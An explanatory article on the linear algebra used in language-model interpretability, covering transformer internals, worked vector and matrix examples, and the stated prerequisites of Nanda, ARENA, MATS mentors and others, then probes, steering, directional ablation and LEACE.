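# How much linear algebra newcomers to interpretability need, and what goes unused

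## What does linear algebra describe inside a language model?

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computations. The field exists because nobody writes that behaviour by hand. Engineers choose a network's structure and training procedure but don't specify what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. Training sets the parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the model does.

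Linear algebra is the mathematics of vectors, which are lists of numbers, and of matrices, which are tables of numbers that turn one vector into another. It matters to interpretability because language models consist almost entirely of matrices. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124,439,808 parameters, according to *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026). About 99.9% of them are entries in matrices. GPT-2 small is tiny and weak by current standards, but teachers like it because its parts are few enough to count, and researchers still experiment on it. For *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026), Bali, Stanley and colleagues trained it from scratch five times to see whether the same internal parts would form each time.

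### What researchers try to find out

On the podcast AXRP, the researcher Neel Nanda compared interpretability to recovering a compiled program's source code. Researchers can inspect all of a model's parameters, but they lack an account of the algorithm those parameters carry out.

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small favours "Mary" as the next word. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested 100,000 sentences of this kind and found that the model rated the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time. They traced this behaviour mostly to 26 attention heads, components that move information between words. Some of these heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer later heads away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name towards the output. The team also found heads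 that make the right answer less likely, and backup heads that take over when researchers disable the main ones. They identified these roles by measuring vectors inside the model and replacing some of them with others.

### Vectors and matrices

A vector such as (3, 4) is a list of numbers. *Geometry and Linear Algebraic Operations*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes two ways to picture it, as a point on a map or as an arrow that goes 3 steps right and 4 steps up. By Pythagoras' theorem, the arrow's length is the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5.

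The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, (3, 4) · (2, 1) = 6 + 4 = 10. It also equals the product of the vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. It is therefore positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are perpendicular, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. All of this holds for vectors with any number of entries, whether 2 or 768.

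A matrix is a table of numbers that acts as a function on vectors. Each entry of the output is the dot product of one row with the input. For example, the matrix M with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) sends (x, y) to (3x, 4x + 5y), so it sends (1, 1) to (3, 9). Functions of this kind are linear, meaning that doubling the input doubles the output, and the output for a sum of two vectors is the sum of their outputs. Knowing that M sends (1, 0) to (3, 4) and (0, 1) to (0, 5) is therefore enough to work out what it does to every vector in the plane. A matrix need not be square. One with 64 rows and 768 columns turns a list of 768 numbers into a list of 64.

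Applying one matrix and then another has the same effect as applying a single matrix, their product. The result depends on the order. If N swaps a vector's two entries, then M followed by N sends (1, 0) to (4, 3), while N followed by M sends it to (0, 5).

### From a token to a prediction

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. It first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models, documents these default settings for GPT-2: 50,257 possible tokens, 768 numbers per vector, 12 layers, 12 attention heads in each layer, and a maximum of 1,024 tokens at a time.

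In GPT-2 small, each token in the vocabulary has its own row of 768 numbers in a large table, the embedding matrix. The model looks up that row and adds another vector of 768 numbers that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream by multiplying a copy of it by a matrix, and writes to the stream by adding a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which gave the field much of this vocabulary, stresses that the stream is only a sum and does no processing of its own. In GPT-2 small, the final vector at any position is the sum of 158 vectors (plus some constants): one for the token, one for its position, 144 from the attention heads and 12 from the other kind of layer, the MLPs.

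An attention head works as follows.

1. Three matrices, each with 64 rows and 768 columns, turn the stream at each position into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. Nanda glosses the query as "what am I looking for" and the key as "what do I have to offer".
2. The head takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at every position up to and including the current one, and divides each result by 8, the square root of 64.
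3. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one.
4. The head averages the value vectors using those weights. A fourth matrix, with 768 rows and 64 columns, expands the average to full size, and the head adds the result to the stream.

In the Mary and John sentences, the heads that copy the name put an average weight of 0.59 on the position of the correct name.

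The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) that follows the attention heads in each layer works on one position at a time. A matrix expands the position's 768 numbers to 3,072, an activation function changes each one separately, and a second matrix reduces them to 768 numbers, which are added to the stream.

After the twelfth layer, a final matrix turns the vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small reuses its embedding table as this final matrix, so the score for "Mary" is the dot product of the final vector with the table's row for "Mary".

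Researchers can split a token's score into one contribution per component, because the final vector is a sum and the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. Suppose, in two dimensions, that one head writes (2, 1), another writes (1, −3), and the token's row is (1, 1). The first head contributes 3 to the score and the second contributes −2. Wang and colleagues used this kind of sum to measure how strongly each head pushed towards "Mary" or away from it.

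Newer models are far larger, and their layers differ in detail. Barez and colleagues list several variants, such as grouped-query attention in Meta's Llama 3, where groups of heads share their keys and values, and mixture-of-experts layers in DeepSeek-V3, which contain many alternative MLPs but run only a few of them for any one token. These variants change what happens inside a layer, but the layer still adds its output to the stream.

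### Where the linear part stops

If every step were linear, twelve layers could do no more than a single matrix, because the product of matrices is another matrix. Dive into Deep Learning points out that a matrix can rotate, stretch and skew space, but cannot treat one region differently from another. Transformers can do more because a few of their steps are nonlinear.

One is softmax, which raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Double the scores to 4 and 0, and the weights become 0.98 and 0.02, which is not double anything. (The scores are not quite linear either. Each multiplies one part of the stream by another, so doubling the whole stream would quadruple them.)

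The activation function in the MLP is another nonlinear step. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smoothed version of the simpler ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. ReLU is nonlinear because applying it to two numbers and then adding the results can give a different answer from adding the numbers first. With 3 and −2, applying ReLU first gives 3 + 0 = 3, while adding first gives 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged.

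Layer normalisation rescales a copy of the stream before each attention layer and each MLP uses it, and rescales the final vector before the last matrix. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scaling and shift. The division makes the operation nonlinear. For example, (3, 1) and (6, 2) both become (1, −1) before the learned scaling and shift, even though the second vector is twice the first.

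Researchers can work around some of the model's nonlinearity. They can run the model once, store the attention weights, and then treat them as constants. In the simplified models that Elhage and colleagues studied, which have no MLPs and whose layer normalisation they set aside, this makes the final scores a linear function of the input tokens. Researchers usually handle layer normalisation by treating its divisor, which is a number on any one input, as fixed. This is an approximation once they change the vectors. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the normalisation before the final matrix leaves their dot products wrongly scaled, and report that more complicated corrections gave similar results.

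No comparable trick exists for the MLPs, and the neatest linear-algebraic accounts of a model tend to describe its attention heads. Elhage and colleagues call their limited progress on MLPs a major weakness of their work. In the Mary and John study, GPT-2 small could no longer do the task once the team had disabled every MLP after the first layer, yet the 26-head explanation leaves the contribution of those MLPs unexplained.

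A transformer multiplies vectors by matrices by design, but whether a concept such as "this text is in French" corresponds to a direction among the model's vectors depends on what training produced. The claim that concepts do correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues separate a weak version (some concepts work this way) from a strong one (all do). The weak version has good support. Simple linear classifiers can detect many properties of a text from a model's activations, the vectors it computes along the way, and adding a vector along a suitable direction can change the model's behaviour as expected. The strong version looks wrong, because a small transformer that Nanda trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) solved it with trigonometric identities, and no set of independent directions captures that well. Barez and colleagues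 conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

### The rest of a linear algebra course

The steps from token to prediction used vectors, dot products, matrices and matrix products. A university course also covers several other ideas. The matrix M from above, which sends (x, y) to (3x, 4x + 5y), can illustrate most of them.

A **basis** is a set of vectors from which every vector in a space can be built in exactly one way. The obvious basis for the plane is (1, 0) and (0, 1), but (1, 1) and (1, −1) also work. The vector (3, 1) is twice (1, 1) plus (1, −1), so its coordinates in the new basis are (2, 1), though the vector itself is unchanged.

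The **rank** of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can output. M has rank 2. The matrix with rows (2, −1) and (4, −2), an example from Dive into Deep Learning, has rank 1 because it maps the whole plane onto a single line. It sends both (1, 1) and (0, −1) to (1, 2), so the input can't be recovered from the output. An attention head compresses what it copies into 64 numbers, so once the attention weights are fixed, its overall effect on the 768-dimensional stream has rank at most 64.

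**Eigenvectors and eigenvalues.** An eigenvector of a square matrix is a nonzero vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. M has eigenvectors (0, 1) and (1, −2), with eigenvalues 5 and 3, because it sends them to (0, 5) and (3, −6). Some matrices have no real eigenvectors. For example, rotating the plane by 90 degrees changes the direction of every nonzero vector.

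**Singular value decomposition (SVD)** breaks any matrix, square or not, into a rotation or reflection, followed by a scaling along perpendicular axes, followed by another rotation or reflection. M sends the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (3, 9) and (3, −1), which are also perpendicular. It stretches them by factors of about 6.7 and 2.2, which are M's singular values. M's eigenvectors, by contrast, are not perpendicular.

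The **determinant** of a square matrix is the signed factor by which it scales area or, in higher dimensions, volume. For M it is 3 × 5 − 0 × 4 = 15, so a square of area 1 becomes a parallelogram of area 15. A negative determinant means the matrix also flips the figure over. A determinant of zero means the matrix flattens space, so nothing can undo it.

A **canonical form** is a standard simplified version of a matrix, reached by changing basis. In the basis of its eigenvectors, M becomes the matrix with rows (5, 0) and (0, 3), which is easier to work with. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (0, 2) has too few independent eigenvectors to form a basis. Its simplest standard version is the Jordan form, which has the eigenvalues on the diagonal and allows some ones just above it.

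GPT-2 small predicts the next word without computing any eigenvectors, SVDs, determinants or Jordan forms. But explaining a computation can require mathematics that isn't used in running it, so this doesn't settle which of these ideas a newcomer needs to learn before starting.

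## What do courses and mentors tell newcomers to learn?

People who train interpretability researchers publish requirements for newcomers that range from no mathematics to that of a strong undergraduate major. *A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, by Neel Nanda and Jess Smith, is the closest to a syllabus. In 2025, Nanda was leading Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and had mentored about 50 junior researchers. The guide is undated, and Nanda published newer advice in September 2025. Nanda and Smith had a reason to keep their list short, because they think most people "wildly overestimate" the skills the field requires and wanted to reassure them.

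### Four core ideas and three extras

In linear algebra, Nanda and Smith want newcomers to understand four things "deeply & intuitively":

- what a basis is
- what it means to change basis
- that a vector space is a geometric object, which doesn't necessarily have a canonical (preferred) basis
- that a matrix is a linear map between two vector spaces, or from one space to itself

All four involve distinguishing an object from the numbers that describe it. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps a vector's two entries, so it leaves (1, 1) unchanged and flips the sign of (1, −1). In the basis of those two vectors, the same map has a different matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, −1).

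Newcomers need this because a model's activations are lists of coordinates, and a researcher who looks only along the coordinate axes can miss a pattern that lies in another direction.

The three extras are SVD, orthonormal matrices (whose columns form an orthonormal basis), and eigenvectors with their eigenvalues. Nanda and Smith phrase each as a question about meaning or purpose, such as why SVD is useful or what a map's eigenvectors mean. They don't ask newcomers to compute an SVD or eigenvectors by hand.

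Their question about orthonormal matrices is how changing to an orthonormal basis differs from any other change of basis. The vector (3, 1) has length √10, about 3.16. In the basis (1, 1) and (1, −1), its coordinates are (2, 1), and applying Pythagoras' theorem to them gives the wrong length, about 2.24. Dividing each basis vector by its length, √2, makes the basis orthonormal. The coordinates become roughly (2.83, 1.41), and the theorem gives 3.16 again.

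When a reader asked about this item under a copy of the guide by Nanda and Smith, Nanda replied that many operations in transformers depend on lengths and angles, which an orthonormal change of basis preserves. Nanda said the most important case was probably a layer reading a feature from the residual stream, which in effect projects the stream onto one direction and discards everything perpendicular to it. An arbitrary change of basis can make perpendicular vectors look non-perpendicular. At least one of the extras therefore bears directly on how transformers work, so the division between core and extra is only a rough guide for newcomers.

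The rest of the mathematics Nanda and Smith list is basic probability (such as expected value, standard deviation, log likelihood and the central limit theorem) and basic calculus, mainly gradients and the chain rule. Together, gradients and the chain rule explain backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each parameter should change during training. The guide spends more time on coding and machine learning than on mathematics, and its most demanding exercise is to write a working GPT-2 by filling in a template. After that, Nanda and Smith think people should start on research questions rather than first learn every skill that would be nice to have.

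### What changed by 2025

By September 2025, Nanda ranked linear algebra well ahead of all other general mathematics, calling it essential and wanting newcomers to think fluently in vectors and matrices. Instead of a topic list, Nanda gave three checks that newcomers could ask a chatbot to test them on. They should understand SVD and why it works, what changing basis means and why it matters, and how low-rank and full-rank matrices differ.

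Nanda kept change of basis in its place, moved SVD up from the extras to the first check, and added rank, which the older guide didn't mention, as the third. He gave no reason for either change, but both topics apply to attention heads. The effect of a head in GPT-2 small has rank at most 64, so the head copies nothing from at least 704 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Someone who has learned only that a matrix is a linear map could easily overlook this.

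Eigenvectors and orthonormal matrices no longer appeared by name. The omission may not mean much, since Nanda offered the three checks only as examples.

Besides linear algebra, Nanda recommended basic probability, information theory, optimisation and vector calculus. The older guide did not include information theory or optimisation. Nanda advised against learning other areas of mathematics, except for fun.

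The newer advice also came with a time limit. Newcomers should spend at most a month on the first stage and then begin small research projects. The month has to cover much more than mathematics. By the end of it, Nanda wanted people to have written a simple transformer, learned to use at least one interpretability library, read some of the literature, and become able to code four techniques:

- activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run of the model with one from another run to see what changes
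- linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the text from activations
- sparse autoencoders, which re-express an activation as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary
- maximum activating examples, which are the texts that make some part of the model respond most strongly

Nanda set no separate allowance for linear algebra, but it can only be a fraction of the month.

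Some of the recommended exercises also need less linear algebra than the checks suggest. One requires only averaging, subtracting and adding vectors, not SVD. The newcomer collects 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, averages the model's activations for each set, and subtracts the sad average from the happy one. Adding the difference to the residual stream should make the model's replies happier.

### What neither list mentions

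Neither of Nanda's mathematics lists names determinants or canonical forms. (The "canonical basis" in the older one is a preferred set of axes, which is a different idea from a canonical form such as Jordan's.)

The absence of these topics from both lists is weaker evidence against needing them than it seems, because both lists also omit the dot product, which everyone doing this research must understand. Nanda presumably took the dot product for granted.

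Assumed prior knowledge doesn't explain the omission of canonical forms well. The older guide spells out ideas as elementary as what a matrix is, and its most advanced entries are SVD and eigenvectors. An author who thought newcomers needed the Jordan form, which courses usually teach after eigenvectors, would have had good reason to add it. Determinants are harder to judge, since many students meet them early and an author might assume readers know them. Nanda left both topics out without arguing that they were useless.

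### How ARENA lowered its stated bar

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a London bootcamp that teaches machine-learning engineering for AI safety. In spring 2023 it wanted participants in its second round to have relatively strong maths skills, for example from about a year of applied mathematics at university. McDougall and O'Rourke (2023) repeated the requirement for the third round in *AI Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA)*, and ARENA still had it for the fifth, in April and May 2025.

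ARENA softened its wording for the sixth round, in September 2025. It wanted people who could code well in Python and had "some knowledge" of the mathematics behind modern AI, which it listed as linear algebra, calculus and probability. It used the same words in its call for the ninth round, scheduled for 5 October to 6 November 2026.

The drop from a year of mathematics to "some knowledge" probably overstates the real change. When ARENA introduced the softer wording, it also announced that the programme would keep the structure of the fifth round, so the course hadn't become easier, at least in outline. ARENA did change its description of suitable applicants, adding that it had no single profile in mind and wanted to keep attracting people from diverse backgrounds. Even under the stricter wording, it had called its criteria guidelines and encouraged people who missed some of them to apply.

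ARENA's preparatory work also hardly changed. Before each round, ARENA sends participants reading and exercises on PyTorch (a software library for building neural networks), einops and "some linear algebra". In 2023 McDougall and O'Rourke expected this to take one to two days. For the ninth round ARENA put it at about eight hours, the low end of that range if they meant working days. ARENA doesn't divide the eight hours by subject, but an even split would give linear algebra less than three hours.

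Nanda and Smith recommend learning einops, a library for rearranging arrays of numbers, together with einsum, a PyTorch function that multiplies arrays once the programmer has labelled their axes. In practice, these programming tools are hard to separate from linear algebra. If a researcher runs GPT-2 small on 10 texts of 20 tokens each, the residual stream at one layer is an array of 10 × 20 × 768 numbers. To compute one attention head's queries, the researcher uses einsum to multiply this array by the head's 64 × 768 matrix, summing over the axis of length 768 and keeping the others. This one line of code multiplies the matrix by 200 vectors, one for each token, and produces an array of 10 × 20 × 64 numbers.

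Nanda and Smith warn that manipulating and multiplying arrays is the main source of mistakes in PyTorch. Some of these mistakes produce no error message. A square matrix and its transpose (the same table with rows and columns exchanged) have the same shape, so code that uses the wrong one still runs. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) sends (1, 1) to (3, 9), but its transpose sends it to (7, 5). A newcomer who knows what the matrix is supposed to do may notice the error.

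These requirements come from ARENA's public calls for applicants, not its course files, so the exercises could use more linear algebra than the calls mention. ARENA's announced topics for the interpretability week of its ninth round include building GPT-2, steering vectors (directions that researchers add to activations to change behaviour), linear probes, and the study of the Mary and John sentences. Several overlap with Nanda's list for the first month.

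### Why other programmes ask for more or less

ARENA aims to produce people with engineering skills. This fits its call for applicants, who need good Python but only some mathematics. MATS, a research fellowship of ten to twelve weeks, is a useful comparison because its mentors run separate streams and set their own requirements.

One of those streams has different requirements for experimental and theoretical work. Its mentors, Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, lead Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory to AI safety. The theory is a mathematical account of how models learn when many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. In MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland*, they ask applicants who want to run experiments for research experience in any field and machine-learning engineering skills at about the level of ARENA. They ask applicants who want to do theory,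 such as proving that a sampling method converges, for research experience in a field like mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. Neither group needs to know singular learning theory before applying.

Other streams differ in similar ways. Arthur Conmy of Anthropic supervises projects that test interpretability techniques on safety problems and compare them with simpler baselines. His main requirement, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, is executing projects fast. He also values a sense of which step to take next and a wish to make interpretability useful, but he doesn't mention mathematics. This makes sense for projects that mostly apply existing techniques. A researcher can train a linear probe with standard software, and the harder questions are whether the probe detects what it should and whether a simpler method would have done as well.

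People who invent methods need more. Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq, of the interpretability company Goodfire, work on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's parameters, as opposed to its activations, into simpler parts. In MATS's *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*, they look for "mathematical depth beyond the basics". Their examples include information theory, dynamical systems and three areas that build on linear algebra:

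- tensor decompositions, which break up arrays with more than two axes, somewhat as SVD breaks up a matrix
- compressed sensing, which recovers a long vector with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements
- representation theory, which studies symmetries by writing them as matrices

Sharkey and Bushnaq deliberately include areas that they think have potential but that the field doesn't yet use widely, so this shouldn't be read as a list of what interpretability researchers use. They also ask for strong engineering and prior interpretability work, and few newcomers could offer all of it. Sharkey described the selection criteria that MATS published for an earlier cohort as an indicative guide, not a score sheet, and reported picking people with varying strengths.

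The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that looks for theoretically grounded explanations of what networks do, requires the most mathematics. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists mathematics at the level of a strong undergraduate major at a top-20 university as essential and basic machine-learning engineering as only a preference, which is almost the reverse of ARENA's priorities. ARC's researchers spend much of their time looking for the right way to formalise a problem, and their projects include estimating a network's average output without random sampling. A related theoretical stream in London, also run through MATS, accepts a comparable background in physics or computer science and treats engineering as optional.

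MATS asks for "serious mathematical maturity" for its whole theory track, which includes interpretability theory, and describes the track's methods as largely "paper, pen, and proof". The track's premise is that experiments on today's models won't settle some of the hardest questions about AI safety. Newcomers who share that view have a reason to learn far more mathematics than Nanda recommends, unlike those who want to test probes on current models.

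A reading group at MIT is at the other end, with no formal prerequisites. Its *Week 0* is an optional unit for participants who are new to machine learning or out of practice. The main resource is about two hours of videos on neural networks, which the organisers consider enough for explaining roughly how training works and describing the basic parts of a transformer. They want conceptual understanding, not hands-on expertise. Someone who can't say which axis to sum over can still follow a discussion of attention, but couldn't write the code for it.

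Jacob Hilton, now one of ARC's mentors, built his deep learning curriculum around papers and exercises on topics relevant to aligning language models. It is for newcomers who already know the basics of deep learning, and Hilton expects most of them to find it challenging, especially without a mentor. Nanda and Smith recommend at least parts of it as a bonus, but note that it has much more content than people strictly need. Because it prepares people for alignment research broadly, its difficulty is weak evidence of how much linear algebra interpretability requires.

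The table compares the main requirements. The times are for preparation before a course or, for Nanda, before research projects.

| Source | Date | Topics required | Topics optional | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and Smith | Undated | Basis, change of basis, vector spaces as geometric objects, matrices as linear maps; basic probability and calculus | SVD, orthonormal matrices, eigenvectors and eigenvalues | None stated |
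| Nanda alone | September 2025 | Fluency with vectors and matrices, with checks on SVD, change of basis and rank; some probability, information theory, optimisation and vector calculus | Other mathematics, for fun only | At most a month, shared with coding, techniques and reading |
| ARENA, second round | Spring 2023 | About a year of university applied mathematics, as a guideline | None named | 1–2 days, shared with PyTorch and einops |
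| ARENA, ninth round | October–November 2026 | Some linear algebra, calculus and probability | None named | About 8 hours, shared with PyTorch and einops |
| MATS, Conmy | Winter 2027 cohort | No mathematics named | None named | None stated |
| MATS, Murfet and Hoogland | Undated | For theory, research experience in mathematics, physics or a similar field; for experiments, no mathematics named | Slight familiarity with singular learning theory | None stated |
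| MATS, Sharkey and Bushnaq | Undated | Depth beyond the basics, for example in tensor decompositions or information theory | None named | None stated |
| MATS, ARC | Undated | Mathematics of a strong undergraduate major | Machine-learning theory, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science | None stated |
| MIT | Undated | None | Introductory videos on neural networks | About 2 hours |

### What applicants have to show

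Selection procedures also show what mentors care about. ARENA's applicants fill in a form, take a coding assessment and have an interview, and ARENA mentions no mathematics test. Murfet and Hoogland look by default for publications as evidence of research ability, for both the theoretical and experimental sides of their stream.

For the 2025 round of his MATS stream, Nanda asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they had learned. He judged the results on clear writing, choice of problem, technical skill and scepticism, among other things. A weak grasp of linear algebra could lead to rejection, but only by making the research worse.

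Nanda welcomed people with any background, and five of the eight participants in an earlier 2025 cohort had done little interpretability before. This is encouraging for newcomers to the field, but most participants in Nanda's four most recent cohorts at that time had probably already taken a linear algebra course. They were largely undergraduates, doctoral students in machine learning and former software engineers, with a few others such as two quantitative traders. MATS as a whole also welcomes technical researchers with no experience of machine learning, but they have usually met vectors and matrices elsewhere.

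Participants in earlier MATS cohorts organised their own study groups on linear algebra, so at least some of them still wanted to know it better after they were admitted.

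## How are directions, projections and bases used?

Much of the everyday work on activations relies on the dot product of an activation with a direction. Researchers use it to detect, remove or strengthen a concept, and to work out which part of a model produced an answer. Choosing the direction is harder than doing this easy calculation, and in late 2026 researchers still disagreed about where to look for the right directions.

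### Splitting a vector in two

The projection of a vector x onto a direction is the part of x that lies along it. If u is a unit vector (a vector of length one), the projection is (x · u)u. For x = (3, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, so the projection is 2.6u = (1.56, 2.08). Subtracting it from x leaves (1.44, −1.08), which is perpendicular to u. The two parts have lengths 2.6 and 1.8, and the squares of these lengths add up to 10, the squared length of x.

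If a direction v does not have length 1, the projection of x onto it is ((x · v) / (v · v))v. With v = (3, 4), which points the same way as u, this is (13/25)(3, 4), or (1.56, 2.08) again. Code that leaves out the division still runs, but it returns (39, 52).

Layer normalisation begins by subtracting the average of a vector's entries from each entry, which removes the vector's projection onto the direction (1, 1, …, 1). GPT-2 small does this 25 times at each token position. For example, the projection of (3, 1) onto the direction (1, 1) is (2, 2), and subtracting it leaves (1, −1). If an attention head adds the same number to all 768 entries of the residual stream, the next normalisation removes it, so it doesn't affect what later layers compute. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives every vector the same length, √768 or about 27.7, before the learned scaling and shift. Many newer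 models, including Meta's Llama family, skip the subtraction and only rescale.

### Detecting a concept with a linear probe

A linear probe computes the score w · x + b for an activation x and outputs "yes" if the score is positive. Researchers find the direction w and the offset b by training on labelled activations, for example ones labelled as coming from harmful or harmless text. If training gives w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −2, the activation (3, 1) scores 0.6, which is a "yes", and (1, 1) scores −0.6, which is a "no". The boundary between the two outputs is a straight line perpendicular to w. Moving an activation parallel to that line doesn't change its score, so the score depends only on the activation's projection onto w.

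Labelled examples are useful for finding harmful text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a project of Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) searched for such text using single neurons, a method that needs no labelled examples. It generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled text.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, at least for texts like those in the training set, but not that the model uses it. If the harmful examples all mention chemistry, the probe may have learned to detect chemistry instead of harmfulness. To find out what the model relies on, researchers change the activations and check how its output changes.

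### Removing a direction or adding one

**Directional ablation** replaces x with x − (x · u)u, the remainder from the worked example. Researchers usually apply it at every token position, and often at every layer. If removing one direction eliminates a behaviour but removing others does not, the model probably depended on that direction for the behaviour.

Switching off a single neuron in an MLP is a special case in which u is one of the MLP's coordinate axes, so ablation sets one number to zero. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of expert neurons' activations to zero on each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%.

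**Steering** replaces an activation x with x + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. The simplest way to compute v is as a difference of means. If two happy prompts give activations (4, 1) and (2, 3), and two sad ones give (0, 1) and (2, −1), the means are (3, 2) and (1, 0), so v = (2, 2). This v also includes any other consistent difference between the two sets of prompts, so if the happy prompts are longer, it may encode length as well as mood.

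Steering changes a concept's strength by the same amount in every activation, while ablation sets it to zero. For example, the activations (3, 1) and (1, 0) have dot products of 2.6 and 0.6 with the unit vector u = (0.6, 0.8). Adding 2u to each activation raises the dot products to 4.6 and 2.6, so they still differ by 2, whereas ablating u makes both zero.

Researchers can also build steering or directional ablation into the weights. Suppose a matrix W maps h to Wh. Adding a second matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th entry of v times the j-th entry of s, changes the output to Wh + (s · h)v. The added term steers the output along v, with a strength that depends on h. Choosing s and v so that this term equals −(u · Wh)u gives directional ablation.

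This algebra explains a result from autumn 2026, when a widely read blog post described how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had improved the mathematics of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by rewriting parts of its MLP matrices without training. The post presented this as a new paradigm in which language models edit weights directly. In *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (2026), ZhiW and three co-authors at UC San Diego showed that the edit was a form of steering. Astra had detected that the small model tended to repeat itself. Astra then generated short synthetic texts with and without repetition, used them to find a direction for looping, and edited the matrices to push activations along that direction, with a strength linear in the current activations. Once the team recognised this formula, they could improve on it by training the vector that sets the strength.

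Steering is also useful for measurement. Language models often describe their attitude to risk one way and act another. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, applied the same steering at the same strength while a model filled in a questionnaire and while it performed a risk-taking task. They compared nine ways of extracting steering vectors in four open models, and found that the directions that changed the answers were largely separate from those that changed the behaviour. A vector that makes a model describe itself as cautious may therefore not make it take fewer risks.

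### How far can anyone trust a direction?

Steering assumes that a longer vector means more of the same concept, and that adding two vectors combines their concepts. Chris Olah of Anthropic called these ideas "intensity as scaling" and "composition as addition" in 2024, when clarifying the linear representation hypothesis. Hewitt (2026) built counterexamples to each in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. In one experiment, adding the same learned vector at four different lengths steered a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment. In another, two vectors each steered well towards a different task, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task.

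Because a model has nonlinear steps, steering along a direction can have an effect at one distance and none at a greater one. Let t be the distance that steering moves an activation. Three ReLU neurons can compute max(0, t − 1) − 2 max(0, t − 2) + max(0, t − 3), which is 0 at t = 1, rises to 1 at t = 2, and is 0 again from t = 3. An effect that depends on this sum appears at t = 2 and is gone by t = 4. Other neurons could respond to other distances.

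Hewitt found the vectors by optimising them to behave this way, so the experiments don't show that an ordinary difference of means would do the same. Hewitt answers the objection that the learned vectors are unnatural by arguing that they steer better than differences of means, and that averages of activations are odd too. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist, and that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts. A researcher who has tested a steering vector at one strength should test it again before using it at another strength or combining it with a second vector.

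### When a perpendicular projection is the wrong one

Directional ablation guarantees that the altered activations have a dot product of zero with u, but a new probe trained on them may still find the concept. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a method from 2023, guarantees that linear probes will fail to find it. LEACE usually uses a projection that isn't perpendicular.

In a two-dimensional example, a concept is present in the activations (3, 2) and (−1, −2) and absent in (1, 2) and (−3, −2). A probe with w = (1, −1) separates the two groups, with scores of 1, 1, −1 and −1. Ablating the probe's direction leaves some of the concept behind. After the ablation, a new probe that predicts the concept is present when the first entry exceeds 2 is right on three of the four activations.

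If the two groups have the same average activation, a linear probe trained with any of the usual loss functions can do no better than ignoring the activations. Here the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference is δ = (2, 0). Ablating the direction of δ makes the averages equal, but it sets the first entry of every activation to zero, and most of the variation in that entry is unrelated to the concept.

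LEACE also subtracts a multiple of δ, but it uses a different direction, s, to calculate how much to subtract. For a concept that is either present or absent, its formula is x − (s · (x − m))δ, where m is the average of all the activations and s = Σ⁻¹δ / (δ · Σ⁻¹δ). The covariance matrix Σ gives how much each pair of entries varies together, and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. In this example Σ has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4), so s = (0.5, −0.5), and the formula replaces each activation's first entry with its second.

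| Concept | Original | Ablating the probe's direction | Ablating the difference of means | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | (3, 2) | (2.5, 2.5) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Present | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |
| Absent | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Absent | (−3, −2) | (−2.5, −2.5) | (0, −2) | (−2, −2) |
| Average squared change | | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |

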